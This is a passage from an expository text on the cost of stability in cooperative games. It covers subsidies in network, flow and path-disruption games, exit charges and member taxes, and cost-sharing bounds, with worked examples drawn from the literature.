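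When fractions are possible, the thicket number is still an upper limit on the ratio, but the worst case on a given network may be well below it. The table below compares the bounds for networks of 100 players, for which √n is 10. The last column gives the highest possible ratio in a superadditive game, or the range in which it must lie.

| Network of 100 players | Treewidth + 1 | Thicket number | Highest possible ratio |
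|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 2 | 1.96 to 2 |
| Grid, 4 by 25 | 5 | 4 | 3.57 to 4 |
| Grid, 10 by 10 | 11 | 10 | 5.26 to 10 |
| Everyone linked | 100 | 50 | 9.1 to 10 |

For the grids, the lower figures come from the row-and-column game. In the 10-by-10 grid, any nine players miss at least one row and one column, so they miss the group formed by that row and column. The hitting size is therefore at least 10. Using each column as a bag gives a vine decomposition of width 10, so the thicket number can't be higher than 10. In the long grid, each column has only four players, so the same construction gives width 4.

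If all 100 players are linked to each other, two bags with half the players each form a vine decomposition, which gives a thicket number of 50. This is half of what treewidth allows but still five times √n, so a sponsor should use √n for a dense network. The lower figure of 9.1 in this case comes from a projective plane with 91 players, plus nine players who contribute nothing.

Lardas, Protopapas and colleagues (2022), in *On Strict Brambles*, call the thicket number the strict bramble number and show that it equals another measure from graph theory, the lexicographic tree product number. It is at least half the treewidth bound, which is the treewidth plus 1, and at most the full bound. For four players who are all linked, the thicket number is 2 and the treewidth bound is 4. For a triangle with one more player attached to each side, both are 3. They also prove that deciding whether the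 thicket number is at most a given size is NP-complete. But a sponsor doesn't need the exact number, because the width of any vine decomposition is an upper limit on the ratio.

A high thicket number also guarantees that some game on the network needs a large subsidy. Bousquet and colleagues prove this by finding a grid inside the network, with connected groups of players as its points. A theorem by Chekuri and Chuzhoy determines how large a grid is guaranteed. It first required a treewidth of about g⁹⁸ for a g-by-g grid. *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (2026) reduces this to about g⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. The highest ratio on a network is therefore at least about the sixth root of its thicket number. Bousquet and colleagues left open how far this exponent of 1/6 could rise, but networks in which everyone is linked show that it can't exceed 1/2.

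A result about brambles leads to an exponent of 1/2, again apart from logarithmic factors. *Constant Congestion Brambles* (Hatzel, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2020) proves that every network of treewidth k contains about √k connected groups, with no player in more than two of them, such that any two groups either overlap or have a link between them. The paper doesn't apply this to games, which would require every two groups to overlap, but a small change to the proof makes them overlap. The proof joins two groups by a path that belongs to the first and stops just short of the second. Extending the path by one player gives the two groups a common member, and still no player is in more than two groups. If each of these groups can win, putting a weight of 1/2 on each shows that the ratio is at least half the number of groups, or about √k/2.

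## Subsidies in network flow games

A network can also determine what a coalition earns. In a threshold network flow game, each player owns one link in a network that carries something, such as oil or data, from a source to a sink. Each link has a direction and a capacity. A coalition wins a prize of 1 if its links alone can carry at least k units, the threshold. Unlike in an interaction network, any group of owners can leave together, even if their links don't touch. Resnick and colleagues, who introduced the subsidy question for these games, suggest that a government might pay to get every owner of a road, pipe or cable to take part.

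### Two tools for bounding the payment

The proofs by Resnick and colleagues rely on two facts that hold for every simple game:

- If m winning coalitions have no members in common, stable payments total at least m. Each of these coalitions must receive at least 1, and nobody's pay counts toward two of them.
- If some set of s players includes a member of every winning coalition, a total of s is enough. The sponsor pays each of these players 1 and everyone else nothing, so every winning coalition receives at least 1.

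If m equals s, the sponsor knows the exact cost without solving a linear program, but the two numbers often differ. For the three men with the trunk, m is 1, s is 2, and the true total is 1.5.

### When any single route wins

When every link has a capacity of 1 and the threshold is also 1, a coalition wins if it owns a complete route from source to sink. Resnick and colleagues call this a connectivity game. The two tools give the same number here.

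A cut is a set of links that includes at least one link from every route. If the smallest cut has c links, paying their owners 1 each is enough, by the second tool. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most the network can carry equals the capacity of its smallest cut, which here is c. Since all capacities are 1, the network can carry c units along c routes that share no links. Each route is a winning coalition, so the total must be at least c, by the first tool. The smallest sufficient total is therefore c, and the subsidy is c − 1.

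For example, suppose six owners each hold one link in a network of three separate two-link routes. The smallest cut has one link from each route, so the total payment is 3 and the subsidy is 2. If the three routes instead meet at a junction, and a seventh owner holds the only link from there to the sink, that link is a cut by itself. The total payment falls to 1 and the subsidy to zero. The seventh owner has a veto and receives the whole prize. The sponsor saves money, but the network fails whenever the shared link does. If the seventh owner had opened a fourth separate route instead, the subsidy would have risen to 3.

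The sponsor has some choice about whom to pay. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that the cheapest payments giving every route at least 1 are exactly the weighted averages of payments to smallest cuts. The six-link network has eight smallest cuts, because a smallest cut can take either link from each route, so the two owners on a route can split their 1 in any proportion.

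It is also easy to check whether a proposed payment is stable. If we treat each owner's pay as the length of their link, the payment is stable exactly when the shortest route has length at least 1. The same methods work when players own the points between links, such as ports or exchanges. We replace each point with two points joined by a link the player owns, and let everyone use the original links for free. The total payment is then the smallest number of players whose removal would disconnect the source from the sink.

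### Paying owners not to compete

Connectivity games with separate routes aren't superadditive, so the √n bound doesn't apply. The owners of the three routes would win three prizes if each group acted separately, but they win only one together, and the subsidy of 2 makes up the difference. With six players, the bound would allow a ratio of at most 2.45, but the actual ratio is 3. If n parallel links run directly from source to sink, their owners are in the same position as the ten contractors, and the ratio is n. If every route has at least ℓ links, c separate routes use at least c × ℓ links, so the ratio is at most n/ℓ.

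A sponsor might still have a reason to pay, such as limiting pollution. Bachrach, Lev and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Weakest Link Games*, describe a product that firms can make by several methods, some dirtier than others. A regulator may want to keep the owners of the dirtier methods from using them. In the paper's model, a coalition earns the value of its best route, and a route is worth only as much as its weakest link. If two separate routes are worth 2 and 1, the grand coalition earns 2 but stable payments total 3, so the subsidy is 1. In general, when networks run side by side in this model, the total stable payment is the sum of the totals for each network.

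No subsidy is needed if the owners earn 1 for every unit they deliver instead of a single prize for reaching a threshold. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites Kalai and Zemel's proof that the core of such a game is never empty. The owners of the three routes then earn 3 in total, the same as the single prize plus the subsidy. The sponsor may therefore be able to choose between paying for each unit of flow and adding a subsidy to the single prize.

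Kalai and Zemel's result assumes that every link has an owner. If some links are public, meaning anyone can use them for free, and each link carries one unit, the core is non-empty only when some smallest cut contains no public links. Suppose a public road with room for one truck leads to two private bridges, each of which reaches the destination. Either bridge owner can deliver one truckload without the other, so each must be paid at least 1. Together they can still deliver only one truckload, so the subsidy is 1. *On the Approximate Core and Nucleon of Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the largest fraction of its own value that every coalition can be guaranteed without outside money. In this example the fraction is one half, and its inverse, 2, is the stability ratio.

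### Higher thresholds

When links have different capacities and a coalition needs k units to win, Resnick and colleagues prove that the total payment never has to exceed F/k, where F is the most the whole network can carry. The sponsor finds a smallest cut and pays the owner of each link in it that link's capacity divided by k. These capacities add up to F, so the payments total F/k. A winning coalition must send at least k units across the cut, so its links in the cut have a combined capacity of at least k, and their owners receive at least 1 in total.

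Links with very large capacities can make this bound far too high. If a single link with a capacity of 50 connects source and sink and the threshold k is 10, the formula gives 5, although the only owner needs no subsidy. A sponsor can avoid this by first capping every capacity at k. The same coalitions still win, since no link has to carry more than k units.

If k is more than half of F, two separate groups cannot both win, because together they would carry at least 2k units, which is more than F. The game is then superadditive, and F/k is below 2, so the subsidy is less than the prize.

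The bound is exact if all links have the same capacity b and the threshold is r times b. The smallest cut then has d = F/b links, so the network contains d routes that share no links, and any r of them form a winning coalition. By the same averaging as for equal votes, these d routes must receive at least d/r in total, which equals F/k. A threshold that isn't a multiple of b has the same effect as the next multiple above it, because every coalition's maximum flow is a multiple of b.

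For the three separate routes with a capacity of 1, the figures are as follows.

| Units needed to win | Total payment | Subsidy | Most that separate groups could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2, the owners can't gain in total by splitting up, so the whole subsidy is needed because coalitions overlap. In any network with equal capacities, separate groups could win a total of d/r prizes, rounded down. Overlap therefore adds less than one prize to the subsidy, and the rest makes up for what the owners would gain by splitting up.

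### Stages in series

Oil may have to pass through a pipeline, then a port, then a refinery. If each stage is its own network and all have the same threshold, stabilizing the whole chain costs only as much as stabilizing its cheapest stage. Resnick and colleagues show that the sponsor can pay only the owners in that stage, because a coalition can't win overall without winning there.

No smaller payment is enough. Let c be the total payment that the cheapest stage requires, and suppose the sponsor pays less than c across the chain. If the owners in any stage receive P in total, at least one winning coalition in that stage receives at most P/c, because otherwise the sponsor could scale up these payments and stabilize the stage for less than c. Taking one such coalition from every stage gives a coalition that wins overall. It receives at most the total payment divided by c, which is less than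 1, so its members would leave.

The cut with the least capacity is not always the cheapest to pay. Suppose the threshold is 10, the first stage has two pipes with a capacity of 9 each, and the second has three pipes with a capacity of 5 each. Both owners in the first stage have a veto, so the chain needs no subsidy. But the smallest cut is in the second stage, where the capacities add up to 15, and F/k would allow a total payment of 1.5.

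A sponsor can get a better bound by treating a cut as a weighted voting game, with capacities as weights and the threshold as the quota. Resnick and colleagues prove that any stable payment for this voting game is also stable in the network if owners outside the cut get nothing. This works for every cut, so the sponsor can try several and use the cheapest. In the example, the first stage gives [9, 9; 10], with a ratio of 1, and the second gives [5, 5, 5; 10], with a ratio of 1.5.

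Dividing a network into stages also saves computation. A chain of ten stages with eight links each has 80 owners, so a linear program for the whole chain would have about 10²⁴ constraints. Solving the stages separately takes ten programs with 255 constraints each.

Finding the subsidy is computationally hard in general, because every weighted voting game is also a flow game, with one link from source to sink for each voter. Standard algorithms find the cheapest way to send k units when each link charges by the unit, but a coalition that leaves must match each member's full pay, however little that member's link carries. Pacchiano and Bachrach's *Computing Stable Solutions in Threshold Network Flow Games With Bounded Treewidth* (2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this version on networks with low treewidth and small whole-number capacities. The algorithm finds the coalition with the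 largest shortfall, so it can serve as the separation oracle for calculating the subsidy.

### Path-disruption games

Some coalitions win by blocking routes instead of providing them. In *Path Disruption Games* (2010), Bachrach and Porat consider players who control points in a network and can set up checkpoints there to stop an adversary from getting from a source to a target. A coalition wins if every route passes through at least one of its points.

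Persien, Rey and Rothe (2016), in *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games*, prove that the subsidy is ℓ − 2, where ℓ is the number of links on the shortest route. They assume that links work in both directions and that the source and target have no direct link. The proof uses the two tools again:

- The shortest route passes through ℓ − 1 players. Every winning coalition includes at least one of them, since otherwise this route would be open. Paying each of them 1 is therefore enough.
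- All the players at a given distance from the source can block every route together, because the adversary can't skip a distance on the way to the target. The distances from 1 to ℓ − 1 give ℓ − 1 winning coalitions with no members in common, so the total must be at least ℓ − 1.

In an example by Persien and colleagues, two players stand next to the source and three next to the target. Either group can stop the adversary on its own, so the subsidy is 1. If ten checkpoints stand one after another on a single road, any one of them can stop the adversary, so the subsidy is nine times the prize. The sponsor owes nothing only if some player has direct links to both the source and the target.

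If players block links instead of points, the same argument gives a total payment of ℓ. This agrees with *Path coalitional games* (Aziz and Sørensen, 2011), which shows that the core is non-empty exactly when a direct link connects source and sink. The smallest cut has c links, so there are c separate routes with at least ℓ links each. The ratio for connecting source and sink times the ratio for disconnecting them is c × ℓ, which is therefore at most n, the number of links. At most one of the two ratios can thus exceed √n. In the network of three two-link routes, the ratios are 3 and 2, and their product equals the number of links, 6.

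Checkpoints may also cost money. A winning coalition then earns a fixed reward minus the cost of the cheapest set of its checkpoints that blocks every route. Persien and colleagues add costs to their five-player example so that the two players near the source can earn 0.4, the three near the target can earn 0.5, and all five together can also earn 0.5. The two groups must receive at least 0.9 in total, so the subsidy must be at least 0.4. With these costs, the shortest route no longer determines the minimum subsidy, but a computer can still find the minimum subsidy in polynomial time. The method builds on work by Aziz and Sørensen, who find the coalition with the largest shortfall by computing a cheapest cut. Their result disproved a claim by Bachrach and Porat that a closely related problem was NP-hard.

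Persien and colleagues also simulated path-disruption games without costs on networks in which a few hubs have very many links. The average subsidy hardly depended on the number of players. In the networks with the most dominant hubs, about 60% of games needed no subsidy, but this share fell quickly toward zero as the hubs became less dominant.

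## Exit penalties and member taxes in place of outside money

The subsidies discussed so far make staying more attractive. An authority with little money but some power over the members can instead penalize leaving, or tax the members to fund the subsidy. These measures all close the same gap between what the group earns and what its coalitions can demand, so the size of one puts limits on the others.

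### Two ways to charge for leaving

An authority can charge every coalition that leaves a fixed amount ε, however many members it has. A division x of v(N) is then stable if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

The divisions that meet this condition at the smallest sufficient ε form the strong least core. If the authority instead charges ε for each member who leaves, a coalition with |S| members pays |S| times as much, and the condition becomes

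x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S| for every coalition S other than N.

The smallest sufficient charge of this kind gives the weak least core. Bachrach and colleagues trace both kinds of charge to a 1966 paper by Shapley and Shubik.

For the three firms that earn 80 in a pair and 100 together, the authority's best option is an equal split. Each pair then gets 66.67, which is 13.33 less than it could earn by leaving. Any other split gives some pair even less, because the three pair totals always add up to 200. The smallest charge that keeps the three together is therefore 13.33 per coalition, or 6.67 per member.

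| Measure | Each firm receives | Outside money | A pair that leaves keeps | A single firm that leaves keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Charge of 13.33 per coalition | 33.33 | 0 | 66.67 | 6.67 |
| Charge of 6.67 per member | 33.33 | 0 | 66.67 | 13.33 |

If a charge works, no firm leaves, so none pays it. The authority must be able to collect the charge but never has to spend any money. The firms bear the cost, because they share 100 instead of 120.

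### Exchange rates

The smallest sufficient subsidy is exactly n times the smallest sufficient charge per member. Bachrach and colleagues credit this result to Bejan and Gómez. The proof converts each measure into the other:

- Suppose a subsidy of Δ is enough. Take stable payments that add up to v(N) + Δ and cut everyone's pay by Δ/n. The payments now add up to v(N), and each coalition S has lost |S| × Δ/n. At a charge of Δ/n per member, S would lose just as much by leaving, so this charge is enough.
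- Suppose a charge of ε per member is enough. Take a division that is stable under this charge and raise everyone's pay by ε. Every coalition now receives at least its full value, so the payments are stable without any charge. They cost v(N) + nε, so a subsidy of nε is enough.

The rule only works if payments can be negative, meaning that some members pay in. Suppose two of ten contractors can each complete a project alone and the other eight contribute nothing. The subsidy is 1, so the rule gives a charge of 0.1 per member. Each of the two strong contractors must then receive 0.9, or 1.8 in total, but the project earns only 1. The other eight cover the difference by paying 0.1 each, which they accept because leaving would cost them the same. If the authority can't make them pay, the charge has to be 0.5 per member. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, without negative payments, the subsidy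 in a monotone game is between 2 and n times the charge per member.

For a charge per coalition there are only bounds. A coalition that leaves has at most n − 1 members, so under a charge of Δ/n per member it never pays more than (n − 1)Δ/n. Charging every coalition this amount is therefore also enough, which gives

subsidy ≥ n/(n − 1) × smallest charge per coalition.

The three firms are exactly at this limit, since 1.5 × 13.33 = 20. In monotone games, the bound holds even if payments can't be negative. A summary table in the 2018 article by Bachrach and colleagues has the factor inverted, as (n − 1)/n, which would suggest that the three firms might need a subsidy of only 8.89.

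In a superadditive game, the subsidy Δ is also at most √n times ε, the smallest charge per coalition that keeps the grand coalition together. The proof uses the earlier result that some balanced weights on overlapping coalitions add up to at most √n and give the largest weighted sum of coalition values, v(N) + Δ. Charging each coalition ε lowers this sum by at most √n × ε. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the reduced sum is at most v(N), so the reduction is at least Δ, which gives Δ ≤ √n × ε.

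When a small charge is enough, this bound on the subsidy is much tighter than the general √n bound. For the three firms, it gives a stability ratio of at most 1 + 1.73 × 0.133 ≈ 1.23, while the general bound gives √3 ≈ 1.73. The actual ratio is 1.2.

The exchange rate depends mainly on the size of the groups that threaten to leave. In the games below, the prize is 1.

| Game | Subsidy | Charge per coalition | Charge per member | Subsidy divided by charge per coalition |
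|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven players, any six can win | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Seven players, any four can win | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 1.75 |
| Fano plane | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 2.33 |
| Ten contractors, any one can win | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |

In each row, the last figure is the number of players divided by the size of the smallest winning coalition. A flat charge replaces the most outside money when small groups can break away, because they have fewer members to share the charge. The ten contractors' figure is above √10 because their game isn't superadditive.

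### A tax on the members

*Preserving coalitional rationality for non-balanced games* (Gonzalez and Grabisch, 2012) describes the tax scheme from Bejan and Gómez's *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games*. In its account, the regulator adds the smallest sufficient subsidy to v(N), chooses a stable division of the enlarged total, and then collects taxes from the players equal to the subsidy. For the three firms, the regulator pays each firm 40 and collects 20 in taxes. With equal taxes, each firm pays 6.67 and keeps 33.33.

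The taxes don't have to be equal. The extended core is the set of divisions of v(N) that a sponsor could make stable by adding just the minimum subsidy, without lowering anyone's pay. For the three firms, these are the divisions of 100 in which nobody gets more than 40. A division of 40, 40 and 20 belongs to the extended core, with the third firm paying the whole tax. A division of 50, 30 and 20 doesn't, because the second and third firms need another 30 to reach 80, which is more than the minimum subsidy of 20. When the core is non-empty, no tax is necessary and the extended core equals the core.

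Every division in the weak least core also belongs to the extended core, since raising each member's pay by the per-member charge makes the division stable. Meir and colleagues conjectured in 2011 that the same is true of the strong least core, and proved it for up to three players.

The choice of tax affects who gains. In an example by Gómez, three players earn 1, 2 and 3 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 7 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 8, players 2 and 3 earn 9, and all three together earn 10. The subsidy is 2, and the only stable payments at that cost are 3, 4 and 5. An equal tax of 0.67 leaves the players with 2.33, 3.33 and 4.33. A proportional tax takes one-sixth of each payment and leaves 2.50, 3.33 and 4.17, so player 1 does better than under the equal tax and player 3 does worse.

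Gómez prefers the proportional version because it never takes more than a player has. In his example, the smallest sufficient flat charge per coalition is 1.33, but player 1 can earn only 1 alone and so could not pay it on leaving. The smallest sufficient proportional rate is 1 minus the inverse of the stability ratio, so the rate is one-sixth for a ratio of 1.2 and one-half for a ratio of 2.

Bejan and Gomez (2012), in *A market interpretation of the proportional extended core*, show that a market can produce the same divisions as the proportional scheme. They represent any game as an economy in which workers can't divide their labor between firms. Such an economy always has an equilibrium if the government taxes income and subsidizes production. At the lowest tax rate that allows an equilibrium, the equilibria produce exactly the divisions under the proportional scheme.

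### Collecting from members who leave

The tax can hold the group together only if members still owe it after they leave. Any two of the three firms together receive 66.67 after tax and could earn 80 as a pair. If each still owed 6.67 after leaving, the pair would keep 66.67 and gain nothing. For a coalition that might leave, the tax works like an exit charge on each member.

If a coalition can avoid the tax by leaving, no choice of tax rates or division of the proceeds can keep the grand coalition together. The payments after tax add up to v(N), and a coalition that leaves keeps its full value. For no coalition to gain by leaving, the payments after tax would have to be in the core, which is empty.

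If the tax is only partly enforceable and the authority can collect at most c from each member who leaves, the sponsor needs to provide Δ − nc, by the same argument as for the charge per member. With a limit of 4 per firm, the three firms need 20 − 12 = 8 from outside.

If only some members can escape the tax, the others may be able to pay all of it. Suppose firm 3 can avoid the tax by moving abroad, but firms 1 and 2 can't. The regulator can tax firms 1 and 2 by 10 each, which leaves the three firms with 30, 30 and 40. Firms 1 and 3 together keep 70, and they would keep the same amount if they left the coalition, because firm 1 would still owe 10. The division is stable, but firm 3 earns more than the others only because it's harder to tax. If firm 2 could move too, firm 1 would have to pay the whole 20 and would keep only 20, which is what it could earn alone before tax.

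A government can usually tax a company whether or not it belongs to a particular project. A private association might ask its members for deposits that they lose if they leave. But two firms that expect 66.67 inside the association and 80 outside it have no reason to join and pay a deposit. Deposits can work if the firms sign before they know which partnerships will be profitable, or if they need something else the association provides.

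An authority can also collect from leavers by setting the price of something that every coalition has to use. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* gives an example with four jobs that take 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of time, where a coalition pays a fee for each machine it uses and also bears the cost of waiting. At a fee of 9.5, the cheapest plan for all four players uses two machines and costs 38, but they can't divide this cost in a stable way. Raising the fee to 10 increases their bill to 39, of which they can stably pay 38. The extra 0.5 collected on each of the two machines covers the remaining 1. A coalition that leaves can't avoid the increase, because it needs a machine too. *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment* develops this approach into a general method that changes existing prices instead of adding special charges for particular coalitions.

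### A separate charge for each coalition

An authority that knows what every coalition can earn can set a different charge for each one. Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, look for the charges with the smallest sum over all coalitions. They show that the authority can reach this minimum by choosing a suitable division of v(N) and charging each coalition only its shortfall, if it has one. The shortfall is the amount by which its members' combined share falls below what the coalition could earn on its own.

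If the three firms split 100 equally, the charge is 13.33 for each pair and nothing for a single firm. The charges add up to 40, compared with 60 under the charge per member and 80 under the flat charge. In another solution with the same sum, the authority charges firms 1 and 3 a total of 40 if they leave as a pair and charges no other group. Payments of 20, 60 and 20 are then stable, just as they were when firms 1 and 3 had no direct link in the interaction network.

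When only the size of a coalition matters, an equal split gives the smallest sum. Zick and colleagues show that if the game is also superadditive, coalitions with at most a third of the players are charged at most half of what they might be charged under a per-member tax set for the worst case. This matters if small groups find it easier to organize.

The sum measures how much the authority interferes with the players' options. It is a questionable measure of what the charges cost, because the coalitions overlap and could never all leave at once. Setting separate charges also requires much more information than setting a flat charge, because the authority must know the shortfall of every coalition rather than only the largest one.

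### Combining a charge with a subsidy

An authority may be able to charge coalitions for leaving, but not enough to hold the grand coalition together. In *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation*, Liu, Qi and Xu (2018) let the authority charge each departing coalition an amount z and pay those who stay a subsidy of ω(z), the smallest that keeps the grand coalition together at that charge.

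For the three firms, each pair must receive at least 80 − z, so the total must be at least 1.5 × (80 − z). The firms earn 100 themselves, which leaves

ω(z) = 20 − 1.5z, for charges from 0 to 13.33.

An enforceable charge of 4 lowers the subsidy from 20 to 14, and a charge of 8 lowers it to 8. In general, each unit of charge lowers the subsidy by the total weight on the coalitions that determine it. In a superadditive game with n players, this reduction is between n/(n − 1) and √n.

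The saving per unit can fall as the charge rises. In another of Qi's examples, four customers have jobs that take 5, 6, 7 and 8 units of time, and they incur costs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively for each unit of time until their job is finished. Any coalition can use a machine of its own. The customers' total cost is 115 if all four share one machine and 60 if each uses a separate one. Without a charge, the subsidy is therefore 55, which only covers the extra cost of sharing. A sponsor might still pay it to free the other three machines. Qi's figures imply the following trade-off.

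| Charge per coalition | Subsidy needed | Saving from each further unit of charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 3 |
| 11 | 17 | 2 |
| 19.5 | 0 | – |

When the charge is 5 or less, the customers' best alternative is for all four to leave separately, so they pay the charge four times in total. Once it passes 5, the first and fourth customers would do better to leave as a pair and pay the charge only once between them. Above 11, the best alternative is for all four to leave as two pairs. Sharing a machine costs each pair more than working separately, but it saves them a charge.

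The first few units of a flat charge therefore save the authority the most. Enforcing a charge of 5 saves it 20, but raising the charge from 11 to 16 would save only 10. Finding the whole trade-off for a large game means solving a linear program at many charges. *Lagrangian heuristic for simultaneous subsidization and penalization* gives an approximate method for games in which customers share the cost of a traveling salesman's route.

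A charge per member gives the customers no reason to leave in larger groups. Each unit of the charge reduces the required subsidy by 4, until the subsidy reaches zero at a charge of 13.75 per member.

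## Subsidies when members share a cost

The customers who share a machine in Qi's example are dividing a bill instead of a gain, and so are the three hospitals. Write c(S) for what it would cost coalition S to serve itself, and xᵢ for what member i pays now. A coalition gains by leaving if its members pay more than c(S) between them, so the charges are stable if

x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

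The sponsor has to pay whatever part of c(N) the members can't stably cover. The recoverable share is the largest fraction they can cover:

recoverable share = (largest total of stable charges) / c(N)

For the hospitals, this share is 7.5/9, or 83%. Some papers also use "multiplicative cost of stability" for this share, so when members share a cost, the term means a number between 0 and 1.

A cost game is subadditive if two separate coalitions never raise their total cost by merging. Without this property, the members may be unable to cover any of the cost, for example if every smaller group gets the service free and only the grand coalition is charged. Crowding can also make merging raise the total cost. For travelers who slow each other down on shared roads, Amar (2026), in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, proves that the subsidy equals the amount by which their joint cost exceeds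 the sum of their separate costs. Two travelers with a cost of 4 each on empty roads and a total cost of 9 on shared ones need a subsidy of 1.

### Why the profit bounds don't carry over

The √n bound limits the subsidy relative to what the members save. Converting a bill into savings doesn't change the subsidy in money, but the savings can be a very different amount from the bill, so the same bound may not hold relative to the bill. Bachrach and colleagues show this with two three-player games.

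| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for one member alone | 10 | 7 |
| Cost for a pair | 10 | 10 |
| Cost for all three | 17 | 17 |
| Largest total of stable charges | 15 | 15 |
| Subsidy | 2 | 2 |
| Recoverable share | 88% | 88% |
| Savings from staying together | 13 | 4 |
| Stability ratio of the savings | 1.15 | 1.5 |

In both games each pair can pay at most 10, so the three members can pay at most 15. The subsidy of 2 is 12% of the bill in both games, but 15% of the savings in game A and 50% in game B. A sponsor who knows only the stability ratio of the savings therefore can't work out what fraction of the bill to expect to pay.

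When costs are subadditive, the savings form a superadditive game, so the √n bound still applies to them. The subsidy is therefore at most (√n − 1) times the savings, and for three players it is at most half the savings. The three-player limit is exact in game B, but in game A it allows a subsidy of 6.5. For large groups, the √n bound can exceed the bill. If a hundred members would pay 1 each alone and 20 in total together, they save 80, and the bound allows a subsidy of 720.

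Another standard conversion sets a coalition's cost equal to the grand coalition's profit minus the profit the other players could earn on their own. This conversion preserves whether the core is empty, but little else. Bachrach and colleagues construct two four-player profit games, each with a stability ratio of 2. After the conversion, the members can cover two-thirds of the total cost in one game and none of it in the other.

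### The logarithmic bound

Bills need a bound of their own. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the recoverable share is at least

1 / (ln n + 1)

in every subadditive game in which adding members never lowers the bill. The proof treats the bill as a set-cover problem. In such a problem, a buyer chooses among packages, each of which serves certain people at a certain price, and looks for the cheapest collection that serves everyone.

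Any game that meets the two conditions can be written in this form. If each coalition T has its own package, priced at c(T), then the cheapest way to serve a coalition S costs exactly c(S). The package for S costs that much, and no collection of packages that serves S costs less, because the buyer can drop anyone served twice from one of the packages and then merge the packages without raising the total.

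By duality, the largest total of stable charges equals the smallest sum Σ δ(S) c(S) over all balanced weights. Each weight δ(S) can be read as the fraction of a package that a buyer purchases. For the hospitals, buying half a standard machine for each pair costs $7.5 million, while the cheapest whole-number purchase costs $9 million. The ratio of the whole-number cost to the fractional cost, here 1.2, is called the integrality gap. The recoverable share is its inverse. Bachrach and colleagues adapt this step from a 1999 theorem by Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi.

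It remains to show that the gap is never more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is less than ln n + 1 when there are at least two players. A standard argument uses a simple buying rule:

1. Buy one package at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest price per person not yet served. Charge each newly served person that price. The charges pay for all the packages, so they add up to at least c(N).
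2. Take any coalition S. While k of its members are still waiting, its own package would serve them for c(S)/k each, so the next member pays at most that much. In total, the members of S pay at most c(S) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).
3. Divide everyone's charge by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The charges are now stable, and they still recover at least c(N) divided by that sum.

Ten members can therefore always cover at least 34% of their bill, a hundred members at least 19%, and a thousand members at least 13%.

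The winning triples of the Fano game also define a cost-sharing game in which stable charges cannot cover the full cost. Suppose seven players can buy any of seven machines at a cost of 1 each, and each machine serves everyone except the members of one triple. Any two triples share a player, so two machines always leave someone out, and serving everyone takes three machines, at a cost of 3. The four players served by a machine could buy it themselves, so stable charges to them total at most 1. Each player is served by four of the seven machines, so adding up these seven limits shows that stable charges to all players total at most 7/4. Charging everyone 1/4 reaches this total, which is 7/12, or 58%, of the cost.

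Larger versions have 2ᵏ − 1 players and need k machines, but the stable charges always total less than 2. With 1,023 players, the bill is 10 and the players can cover only about 20% of it. The recoverable share can therefore fall toward zero at a logarithmic rate, and Bachrach and colleagues note that the constant in the bound is essentially the best possible. They also cite a 2005 payment rule by Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani that guarantees a share of 1/(ln n + 1) in set-cover games and gives members no reason to misreport what the service is worth to them. Preventing misreporting therefore adds almost nothing to the subsidy needed in the worst case.

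### When only the number of members matters

If the bill depends only on how many members a group has, they can always cover more than half of it. Let c_k be the cost for k members, and choose k so that the cost per head, c_k / k, is as low as possible. Charging everyone this amount is stable, and no larger total is, so

recoverable share = (n / c(N)) × (c_k / k).

Groups of at most k members can serve everyone if there are ⌈n/k⌉ of them, so c(N) is at most ⌈n/k⌉ × c_k. The share is then at least n/k divided by ⌈n/k⌉. This fraction is smallest when k = n − 1, because almost everyone fits into one group but the last member needs a second. The result is

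n / (2(n − 1)) = 1/2 + 1/(2n − 2).

The hospitals would be exactly at this limit if nobody sold the advanced machine. They would have to buy two standard machines for $10 million and could still cover only $7.5 million, or 75% of the cost.

Bachrach and colleagues state this bound for all subadditive games of this kind, but it also requires that adding members never lowers the bill. Suppose any member alone costs 10, any pair costs 1 and all three cost 11. Merging separate groups never raises their total cost, so the game is subadditive, but the members can stably cover only 1.5 of the 11.

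### Connecting customers to a source

Some cost-sharing games never need a subsidy. Suppose customers want to connect to a common source, such as a power station, and each possible link has a price. If a coalition can route only through its own members, its cost is that of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects them all to the source. Granot and Huberman showed in 1981 that the core of this game is never empty.

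One stable division charges each customer for the first link on his or her path to the source in the cheapest tree for everyone. To see why, suppose a coalition S builds its own tree, and everyone else keeps the link he or she is paying for. Each outsider can still follow these links until they reach the source or a member of S, so everyone has a connection. This network must cost at least as much as the cheapest tree:

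c(S) + (charges to everyone outside S) ≥ c(N).

The charges to all customers add up to c(N), so the members of S pay at most c(S) and have no reason to leave.

A coalition may also be able to route through points outside it. The cheapest network is then a Steiner tree, and the core can be empty. Suppose there are three customers and three relay stations. Each station has a link to the source, and each pair of customers has one station linked to both of them. Every link costs 1. A pair can connect through its shared station for 3, so it will not pay more than that. Connecting all three customers takes two stations and five links, which cost 5. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 9 and counts each customer twice, so the customers will pay at most 4.5 in total and need a subsidy of 0.5.

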